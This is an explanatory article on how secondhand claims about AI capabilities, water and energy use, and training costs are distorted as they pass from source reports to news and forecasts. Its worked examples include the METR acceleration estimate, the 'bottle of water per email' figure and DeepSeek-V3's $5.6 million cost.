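# How secondhand claims about AI capabilities and costs spread and shape risk perception

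## What a secondhand claim is and what calibrated judgment means

A secondhand claim about AI is a statement about what an AI system can do, what it costs or how dangerous it is, made by someone who did not take the measurement, run the test or hear the original remark. Much of what the public knows about AI is secondhand. People read that a model passed an exam, that a chatbot query uses a bottle of water, or that experts fear extinction, but few see the study, estimate or survey behind the claim.

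Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model solved 80 of 100 programming tasks under three conditions. The model had ten tries at each task, and the laboratory counted a task as solved if any try worked. A skilled programmer could finish each task within an hour. The model had to work without looking anything up. A newspaper columnist then writes that the new model "solved 80 percent of the programming tasks in its latest test", without mentioning any of the conditions.

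The columnist's sentence is a secondhand claim. A claim's provenance is the record of where someone first made it and who passed it on. Here, the claim went from the laboratory's report to the column. Each of the three conditions is a qualifier, a detail that limits a claim, such as the model, date, sample, assumptions or degree of uncertainty. A distortion is a change of meaning between the original claim and a retelling, which can overstate or understate the original.

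The column is accurate word for word but misleading, because most readers will take it to mean that the model succeeds four times out of five when asked once. If the tasks are equally hard and the tries independent, a model needs only about a 15 percent chance per try to solve 80 percent of tasks within ten tries, since 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. Omitting the ten tries makes the model look better than it is. The column also omits the ban on looking things up, which understates what the model could do for a customer, who would let it search.

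In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from scientific papers with reports of the same findings in news articles and tweets. Annotators judged the causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism of the findings. A change in any of these between paper and report counts as misreporting, so hedging too much distorts a finding, as does hedging too little. Of the findings that papers stated as certain, 15 percent became uncertain in the reports, and 13 percent of the uncertain ones became certain.

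People cared about where claims came from long before anyone studied news. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, professional memorizers handed down the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, for nearly a millennium, and scholars checked each link in a report's chain of testimony before accepting it as authentic.

### Misinformation, rumour and hype

Several familiar terms overlap with "secondhand claim" but don't mean the same thing. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* sorts bad information by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. Mal-information is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private things public.

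None of these covers the columnist, who wrote a true sentence in good faith. If a reader tells a friend that the model gets four tasks in five right on the first try, that is misinformation. If a rival company's publicist knows about the ten tries and spreads the same false version to frighten customers, it is disinformation. "Secondhand" describes only the speaker's relation to the evidence, and a secondhand claim may be true or false, careful or careless.

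A rumour is an unconfirmed claim in circulation, often of unknown origin, whereas a secondhand claim can have a complete public record of where it came from.

Hype is harder to separate, because people use the word for almost any enthusiasm about AI. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines it as performance claims, capability stories or system descriptions that lack rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Her standard is strict enough that a researcher who says a model understands language, when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test, is engaging in hype. The philosopher Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), emphasizes the "overinflation" of capabilities and performance. Under both definitions, hype always overstates AI, while a distortion can also make AI look weaker, cheaper or safer than it is. Hype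 can also be firsthand. Thais traces much of it to researchers and developers, and cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark to advertise a better result. Because she defines hype by the support a claim has when it is made, a claim can be hype and still prove true later.

### The usual route from measurement to forecast

A claim about AI typically begins with the people who did the work and ends as an input to somebody's prediction.

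| Stage | What writers tend to add | What they tend to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, company post or personal post | The figure, its conditions, a short headline version | Trade secrets, unflattering results |
| Blog or social media | Commentary, a first inference | Error margins, sample, definitions |
| News article | Background, outside comment, a sharp opening | Conditions in the opening, which often return further down |
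| Op-ed | A moral or a demand | The remaining conditions, often the link to the source |
| Hearing or official report | Authority, a permanent record | The name of the original source |
| Forecast | A date or a probability | The uncertainty of the starting figure |

Individual writers depart from these tendencies, sometimes for the better. A finding from November 2026 went through several of the stages within a month. It first appeared in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR's staff study internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, gave the result with nearly all its qualifiers. Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as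 it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, opened by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This broadened METR's finding from improvement on well-specified tasks to development in general, and changed the baseline from nineteen months to "a year ago". The story restored the words "well specified tasks" further down. On a Utah news site, the page description for KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* read "twice as quickly as last year", without the "around". Many people see only that description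 in a search result or a shared link. The changes are small, but each makes the finding a little broader or firmer than METR had made it.

White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, restored the qualifiers when a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the report. Her reply limited the claim to well-specified tasks, gave the correct baseline and used the words "with substantial uncertainty" for the share of the acceleration due to AI, but left out the interval. Official documents don't always identify their sources. A letter to a minister from another Commons committee, House of Commons (2026), introduces an AI incident with "as has been widely reported" and names no report.

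Claims can also skip stages. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on social media that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had pushed the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) retold this as a claim about "their frontier models, for the most part", and drew a worrying conclusion for treaties that would police AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user soon inferred that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that an international pause could therefore not last as long. This forecast came straight from a forum post, with no article, op-ed or hearing in between. Some hours later a third user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most models released this year" leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Meanwhile,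 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) had carried the same statement into Chinese with its wording intact, so the number of steps in a chain does not by itself predict how distorted the claim becomes.

Influence also runs back to the source of a claim. Thais describes a cycle in which press coverage and science fiction shape how developers imagine and describe their own systems, and those descriptions then feed the next round of coverage. The Commons correspondence is a milder case, in which legislators' questions about a published report prompted a new company statement for others to quote.

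### Why readers have to take someone's word

Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, finds that people know very little entirely unaided. They learn even their own birthdays from others. People therefore rely on testimony for much more than AI, but they rely on it unusually heavily for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, for several reasons.

The strongest models are often unreleased. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. 机器之心 identified three internal models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, that nobody outside the company could try. Governments do not always get access either. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported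 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

Companies also disclose little about what their models cost to make. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That edition added indicators and companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Training data and training compute, the computation that accounts for much of a model's cost, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Outsiders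 then have to estimate, and they can be wrong for years without knowing it. According to McCandlish, people have tended to overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models.

A reader who can see a result may still be unable to interpret it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A five-point gain on one test may reflect a large improvement or a trivial one, and a reader needs an expert to say which. Experts, however, may be unable to show their evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" but refused to give the committee the full text. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that Parliament needs the evidence to judge the risks, and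 asked for a confidential copy.

Finally, AI capabilities change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A correct statement about last year's best model can be badly out of date this year, and a writer who leaves out the date usually makes AI look weaker than it is.

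Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe something on another person's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, one could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger. Non-reductionists hold that we are entitled to believe what people say unless we have good reason to doubt it. They object that reductionists demand too much, since a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer.

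The reductionist demand for independent reasons to trust a source is very hard to meet for claims about frontier AI, since a newspaper reader knows METR's reputation only from other people's reports. But the presumptive right to believe what one is told is easy to abuse when a claim has been retold several times. Provenance helps on either view, because it gives the reductionist some of the reasons she wants and can show the non-reductionist grounds for doubt, such as a missing date or a link that leads to another retelling.

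### Calibration and the Brier score

A person's judgment about uncertain claims is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often those claims turn out true. If a reader gives each of ten claims about AI a 70 percent chance of being true and seven prove true, the reader's probabilities fit the facts. If only four do, the reader was probably overconfident, and if all ten do, probably underconfident.

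Ten claims are too few to test calibration well. If a perfectly calibrated reader gives each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, exactly seven will turn out true only about 27 percent of the time, and between five and nine will about 92 percent of the time. These figures assume the claims are independent, so ten articles that copy one report count as one claim.

The Brier score measures accuracy claim by claim. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

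Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A reader who gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false. Over ten such claims, seven of them true, the reader's average score is 0.21. A reader who gives every claim a 50 percent chance always scores 0.25.

If claims of some type are true with frequency *q*, a person who assigns each one probability *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is uncertainty that the person can remove only by learning more about the individual cases. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

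This score can measure how much the columnist's omission worsens a reader's forecast. Suppose the invented model's true rate of solving a given task from the test on its first try is 15 percent. A reader who knows about the ten tries and works out the rate answers 15 percent and can expect a score of about 0.13. A reader who has seen only the column answers 80 percent and can expect 0.55, far worse than the 0.25 of someone who had read nothing and said 50 percent.

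Calibration is only part of accuracy. The reader who gave all ten claims 70 percent had no idea which three were false. Someone who gave the seven true claims 90 percent and the three false ones 10 percent would score 0.01, despite being slightly underconfident.

Calibration is also unrelated to calmness. Two people may both put the chance of a serious AI accident at 2 percent, and their judgment is equally accurate even if only one of them loses sleep over it. How much to worry and what to do also depend on the size of the possible loss. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion is worth taking, on average, if the probability of that loss is above 0.1 percent. Better information may frighten or reassure people, depending on whether they had underestimated or overestimated the risk.

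A single outcome cannot show whether 2 percent was the right probability for a catastrophe. Tests of calibration have to use questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a model will reach a given score by a given date, or what a survey of researchers found.

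## Water and energy per prompt: how an estimate became a fact

The best-known claim about AI's effect on the environment is that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email. It began as a calculation by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and reached the public through a graphic in the *Washington Post* in September 2024.

### The estimate for GPT-3

Ren and three colleagues had already estimated the water use of GPT-3, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. A data centre uses water in two places. Onsite, many centres evaporate water to carry away the heat of the servers. Offsite, power stations evaporate water while generating the electricity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, add the two together:

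water = energy × (onsite water per kWh + overhead × offsite water per kWh)

Energy here means the electricity the servers use for one request. Overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the servers' share, about 1.17 in Microsoft's US data centres. For the US average, the paper uses 0.55 litres of onsite water and 3.142 litres of offsite water per kilowatt-hour (kWh). It assumes that a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output takes 0.004 kWh, or 4 watt-hours (Wh):

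0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) L/kWh ≈ 0.0169 L

The estimate is 16.9 millilitres (mL) of water per request, of which 2.2 mL evaporates at the data centre and 14.7 mL at power stations. A 500 mL bottle covers about 30 requests. The number of requests per bottle varies by location, from about 10 in Washington State to 70 in Ireland, and the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 50.

The 4 Wh figure was partly secondhand. OpenAI had stated, without giving details, that GPT-3 needs about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages. Li and colleagues suspected that this covered only the energy used by the graphics chips while the model was generating text. They called their own figure conservative because another team had measured about 16 Wh per request for a model of similar size.

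### From 17 millilitres to a bottle

The *Post* wanted a figure for GPT-4, a newer and larger model. Verma and Tan, in *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, worked with Ren's group to find out what a 100-word email costs. illuminem's *A bottle of water per email*, a summary of the article, gives the two numbers that became famous, 519 mL of water and 0.14 kWh of electricity. The same method produces the bottle:

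0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.14) L/kWh ≈ 0.52 L

This calculation has no separate multiplier for overhead. Adding one would raise the result to 0.59 litres, so Ren had probably included the overhead in the 0.14 kWh. Only about 77 mL of the bottle would evaporate at the data centre. Nearly all the increase since GPT-3 came from the energy figure, which was 35 times higher.

No published work explained that energy figure. The article's methodology note credited the calculation to Ren and referred readers to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* for the details. The paper gives the formula but no energy figure for GPT-4. It says only that GPT-4 could use substantially more energy than GPT-3 and that no official information exists.

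Other outlets soon made the number look better supported than it was. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) attributed it to "original research" by the newspaper and the university and linked it to the GPT-3 paper, so a reader could reasonably suppose that the paper contained the result. *Fortune* ran the figure in September 2024 and again in January 2025. The January article, *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* (Thier, 2025), explained the water use purely as cooling, although power stations accounted for most of it. It also equated one in ten US residents with 16 million people, when a tenth of the population is about 34 million.

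Andy Masley's blog post *I might have found the specific way* collects many more retellings. Masley heads an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., and has spent much of his time disputing claims about AI and the environment. His list runs from the week of the article to February 2026 and includes the fact-checking site Snopes. One headline, from Tom's Hardware, read "up to 3 bottles". That fits the GPT-3 paper's factors for Washington State, which give 0.14 × (0.95 + 9.50) ≈ 1.46 litres. The state gets most of its electricity from dams, and the method counts evaporation from the reservoirs behind them. A popular TikTok video on the list left out the email and claimed that each prompt uses a whole bottle.

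### Reconstructing the 140 watt-hours

Ren never published his derivation, so Masley tried to work it out from remarks Ren had made on a podcast. Ren said that people commonly believe GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that he had estimated its energy use from small open models. He said that writing two emails with GPT-4 would take as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. The car uses about 273 Wh per mile, so each email would take about 137 Wh.

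Masley then looked for the small model. Ren had mentioned Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and emails of 100 to 200 words. Ren's team later estimated in a paper that this model uses 17 Wh for 500 words, which scales down to 5.1 Wh for 150. GPT-4 is rumoured to be about 26 times larger, and 26 × 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh, close to the *Post*'s 140.

If Ren did calculate it this way, Masley finds four errors:

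| Suspected error | Masley's reasoning | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all of GPT-4's parameters | GPT-4 was reportedly a "mixture of experts", which uses only some 280 billion of them at a time | 6 times |
| Scaling energy in proportion to output length | Energy for Llama-3-70B probably rises more slowly than the number of words | 1.5 times |
| Using research measurements | A later Microsoft paper found that such estimates can exceed real-world use | 4 to 20 times |
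| Calling a 150-word email a 100-word one | The newspaper may have taken the low end of Ren's range | 1.5 times |

Multiplying these gives 54 to 270, and dividing 140 Wh by that range gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley presents this as a reconstruction, and parts of it are weak.

One problem is that a different calculation also gives 140 Wh. Less than three months after the *Post*'s article, Ren co-wrote *A Water Efficiency Dataset for African Data Centers* (Shumba, Tshekiso and colleagues, 2024), which took GPT-4's energy use from a public online calculator. The paper reports 232 Wh for an email of 250 tokens, the word fragments that models generate. That is about 0.93 Wh per token, so 140 Wh would be enough for 150 tokens, a plausible length for 100 words. The calculator fits a curve to measurements of open models and extends it to larger ones, much like the method Ren described on the podcast.

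The calculator already allowed for a mixture of experts. If Ren used it, he didn't make the sixfold error, and we don't need to assume that the newspaper shortened the email to explain the figure. The main fault would be that the calculator ignored batching, which means running many users' requests on a server at once. It isn't certain that Ren used the calculator, because Shumba and colleagues took their results from it in November 2024, two months after the article. Ren had also said that two Llama emails use about one full iPhone charge, or some 14 Wh. Masley's method gives 10 Wh for the two emails, which is closer to Ren's figure than the calculator's result of about 5 Wh.

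Masley's correction for output length fails even on his own account. Ren's team started from measurements of replies of up to 350 tokens and scaled them up proportionally to about 660 tokens, or 500 words. Masley scales the result back down proportionally to 150 words. The two steps cancel, so an error in the 500-word figure does not affect the estimate for the email. Without this correction, his total reduction falls to a factor of between 36 and 180, and the email takes 0.8 to 3.9 Wh.

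The range of 4 to 20 for research measurements matters most and is hard to determine precisely. Shumba and colleagues give a reason to expect high energy use in practice. Companies have to answer users quickly and keep enough servers for the busiest hours, so much of their hardware is underused at other times.

But 140 Wh is very hard to defend as a typical figure, however Ren reached it. Masley points out that GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so at 140 Wh one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. But a server answers many people at once, each within seconds. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates about 2.0 Wh for a short GPT-4 prompt and 6.5 Wh for a medium one. The *Post*'s figure is 70 times the estimate for a short prompt.

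### Ren's revision

In May 2026 Ren told Masley by email that his 2024 estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based", and that people should not apply it to ChatGPT in general or to today's optimized systems. Ren now estimates that an average chatbot prompt uses about 15 mL of water including offsite use, with roughly 5 mL used in the data centre. Masley made the exchange public, so most people who hear of the revision get it secondhand from a critic of the original figure.

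Ren called the estimate outdated, whereas Masley thinks it was wrong from the start. A fall from 519 to 15 mL in under two years is possible. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy use of a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a single year. However, the server-time calculation applies to GPT-4 as it ran in 2024, and it favours Masley's view. Ren's new figure is also close to his group's earlier estimate of 16.9 mL for GPT-3.

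### The companies' low figures

The companies' own numbers are far smaller. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the electricity the company's servers used in May 2025, including idle machines and overhead. They found that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 mL of water, about five drops. To get the water figure, they multiplied the energy use, without overhead, by Google's average cooling-water use of 1.15 litres per kWh.

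*Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that the published figure leaves out the water that power stations use. At the US average in Ren's formula, 0.24 Wh of electricity would add about 0.75 mL, for a total near 1 mL, which is still tiny but four times the published figure.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google nonetheless compare their 0.26 mL with the GPT-3 paper's earlier estimate of 50 mL. That estimate is the top of the paper's range and includes water used by power stations. The paper's average for onsite water alone was 2.2 mL, so the like-for-like difference is about eightfold rather than nearly 200-fold. They also compare their figure with the French company Mistral's 45 mL for a reply of about 400 tokens, but that number comes from a life-cycle assessment, which usually counts much more than cooling.

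Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water. Gizmodo reported that he gave no evidence or source for these figures. He seems to have counted only the water used to cool data centers, because generating 0.34 Wh of electricity would itself take about 1.1 mL of water at the US average.

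Altman has also rebutted a stronger claim than the *Post*'s figure of one bottle of water, which is about a seventh of a gallon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports that he called claims of gallons of water per query "completely untrue, totally insane".

### How boundaries change the answer

| Estimate | Request | Energy | Water | What the water includes |
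|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, 150 to 300 words of output | 4 Wh | 16.9 mL | Cooling and power stations |
| Verma and Tan | GPT-4, 100-word email | 140 Wh | 519 mL | Cooling and power stations |
| Altman, 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL | Not stated, probably cooling |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Cooling |
| Ren, 2026 | Average chatbot prompt | Not stated | About 15 mL | Cooling and power stations |

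The *Post*'s water figure is about 2,000 times Google's. The difference in energy accounts for a factor of nearly 600, and the difference in water counted per kWh for only 3.4. Because most of the gap comes from the *Post*'s energy figure of 140 Wh, changing which water is counted would not bring its estimate of a bottle in line with Google's.

Among the other figures, what an estimate counts makes a large difference. Including the water used at power stations quadruples Google's figure. The length of the prompt can matter even more. *How Hungry is AI?* reports that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, uses 1.1 Wh for a short prompt and 11.6 Wh for a long one, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses 0.9 Wh and 4.2 Wh. Together, these two choices can change an estimate by a factor of 20 to 40, which is less than the 65-fold gap between Google's 0.26 mL and the 16.9 mL for GPT-3.

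Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a median. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, find the one that handles the middle prompt, and report that model's average. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The figure fairly describes an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. It also excludes the energy used to train the models and doesn't cover requests for images or video.

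Apart from Ren's newer estimate, all the figures in the table are from mid-2025 or earlier. None of them describes the models on sale at the end of 2026, which may use more or less water or energy per request.

### The almond

In September 2026 Altman said on a podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing a single California almond. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he was quoting from memory and might be off, but thought the figure was in the right range. Media Bias Fact Check's *MBFC's Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 09/09/2026* (2026) records that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False. PolitiFact found that Altman had combined an unverified low estimate for ChatGPT with a high one for almonds, and that 1,000 to 10,000 prompts per almond was more likely.

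Altman's comparison of one almond to 38,000 queries matches his earlier figure of 0.32 mL per query if an almond needs about 12 litres of water. Adding ChatGPT's share of the water used by power stations raises the figure to about 1.4 mL per query, which makes an almond equal to some 8,800 queries. With Ren's figure of 15 mL, an almond equals about 800. Altman exaggerated the contrast, but even with the lower counts, a single query uses very little water compared with an almond.

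Nobody outside the company can determine the exact ratio. According to the Water Education Foundation's summary of a fact-check by the news site CalMatters, experts cannot verify Altman's numbers from public data, and the water an almond needs varies widely by place and year.

### A thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* contained a much larger error than Altman's, but one that overstated water use. According to WIRED (2025), the book said that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population consumed.

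Masley questioned the number, and Hao and a Chilean collaborator traced the mistake to a government document. It labelled the residential water use of Cerrillos, a community of about 88,000 people, in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). A rough check would have exposed the error, because the figures as labelled work out to about 0.16 litres per resident a day, less than a glass. In cubic metres, they work out to a believable 159 litres.

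Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation. Google's environmental report allowed for 169 litres per second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 4.5% more than the 5.10 billion litres for the residents. In the new text, Hao therefore writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population".

The argument continued after the correction. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at only about 0.22. Hao's 169 litres per second is the most Google could have drawn, and some critics wanted her to reduce it to reflect likely use. She declined because researchers do not agree on how much to reduce it, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought a 48 percent increase for its data centres in Aragon, Spain.

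Hao also changed the verb in the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That figure, a projection from Ren's group, is for withdrawal, which means all the water taken from rivers, lakes and the ground, much of which goes back. The group projects about one-eleventh as much consumption, which is the part that does not return directly.

Hao could find and fix the unit error within weeks because the book's figure was traceable to a document others could read. The 140 Wh estimate behind the bottle-of-water claim had no such document, and people are still guessing how Ren produced it.

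### One prompt and one town's water

An individual user's chatting uses little water on any of the credible estimates. Twenty prompts a day at Ren's figure of 15 mL each use 0.3 litres, about 0.2 percent of what a resident of Cerrillos uses at home. Masley said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he knew of no major researcher who finds individual chatbot use worth worrying about compared with people's other uses of energy and water.

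Ren remains more worried than Masley about AI's total water use, which could be large even if each prompt uses little. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren co-wrote, estimates that US data centres could account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, if they use water as intensively as in 2024. Their share of water consumed would be higher, at 4 to 7 percent, because they evaporate about three-quarters of what they take.

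The strain comes mostly on hot days, when data centres and other users both need the most water. On the day it uses the most water, a data centre often needs six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Water systems have to be built for that peak, which an annual total doesn't show. In Newton County, Georgia, a new data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, possibly all the spare supply, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues project that data centres nationwide will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry cuts its water use per unit of computing by 10 percent a year, the projected range falls to 227 to 604 million.

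Cooling data centers without water increases demand on the electricity grid. At one company's planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, and a dry system would give up that saving.

The article that popularized the bottle-of-water estimate also contained firmer evidence about local water use. Verma and Tan reported that data centres run by companies such as Microsoft used around 6 percent of the water in West Des Moines, Iowa, according to the water department's records. They also reported that Google's data centres used nearly a quarter of the water supply in The Dalles, Oregon, which became public only after a newspaper's long court battle. Thier's retelling repeated the bottle estimate but left out both percentages.

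Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, counts more than 50,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water in the first half of 2026, up from about 24,000 in all of 2025. Researchers still have to estimate much of what those stories report, because many large operators do not disclose water use for individual sites. Masanet shows that differences in study design alone can change an estimate for US data centres about 24-fold. When Altman made his almond comparison, California's governor was deciding whether to require disclosure. Becker (2026), in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, reported that AI companies were fighting the legislation.

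## Training costs: figures that measure less than readers think

The best-known figure for the cost of building an AI model is $5.6 million, for a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek published its calculation and noted what the figure left out. Readers still took it to cover far more than it did, partly because "the cost of a model" can mean several very different sums.

### What "the cost of a model" can mean

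Developers train a language model by running large amounts of text through specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of such runs and companies' related spending. Most of the examples below come from that paper.

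| Meaning of "cost" | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, by wear | Value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity | GPT-4: $40 million |
| Final run, by rent | Chip-hours at a market price | About twice the cost by wear, on average |
| Computing for one model | Also failed runs, experiments and evaluation | 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run |
| Development of one model | Also research staff | Staff are 29 to 49 percent of the total |
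| Hardware purchase | Everything the company buys before it can start | GPT-4: $800 million |

The two GPT-4 figures differ twentyfold because the chips remain useful after the run ends. Cottier and colleagues charge a run only for the value its chips lose in the meantime:

cost by wear ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the 0.32 comes from assuming that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year. Electricity made up only 2 to 6 percent of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely.

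Data costs are harder to categorize. A company may license text, pay people to write examples or have another model generate them, and only the last appears as a computing cost. The breakdown by Cottier and colleagues covers hardware, energy and research staff but has no separate line for data that a company buys.

Research that doesn't belong to any single model can cost more than all the final runs together. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Total research computing at these companies therefore cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. This multiple is higher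 than the 1.2 to 4 in the table mainly because it includes basic research and unreleased models.

### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost as a multiplication:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5,576,000

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of the total. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. That rate was an assumed rental price, not an amount anyone paid. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules.

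The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report limits the total to "the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes. The calculation doesn't include salaries either. It also seems to omit the cost of making an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The $10,000 listed for post-training can hardly have covered that cost.

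Some people doubted the figure from the start, but the number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and the amount of training text, close to the reported 2.8 million.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost of developing V3. Applying the multiple of 1.2 to 4 gives a computing cost of $7 million to $22 million. If DeepSeek's research budget resembled those of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, that cost would be $25 million to $58 million. Both ranges are rough and leave out staff and purchased data.

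Later writers repeated the number without the sentence that followed it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to make their own model, lists $5.576 million under "Training effort & cost". A government that budgeted from that figure would leave out the cost of experiments and researchers. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the cost to a revised V3 from March 2025, which didn't exist when DeepSeek calculated it. It then compares the $5–6 million with "approximately $100M" for OpenAI's GPT-4o, without showing that the two figures cover the same expenses.

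One fact-check misidentified the source of DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost. In a case from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI system checked a sentence that gave V3's training as "2,788M" GPU-hours. The system correctly spotted that a comma in place of the decimal point made the number a thousand times too large. But it also called the $5.6 million a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper did not report. The paper reports it in a table and again in the text. The human reviewer marked the system's verdict as correct.

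### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

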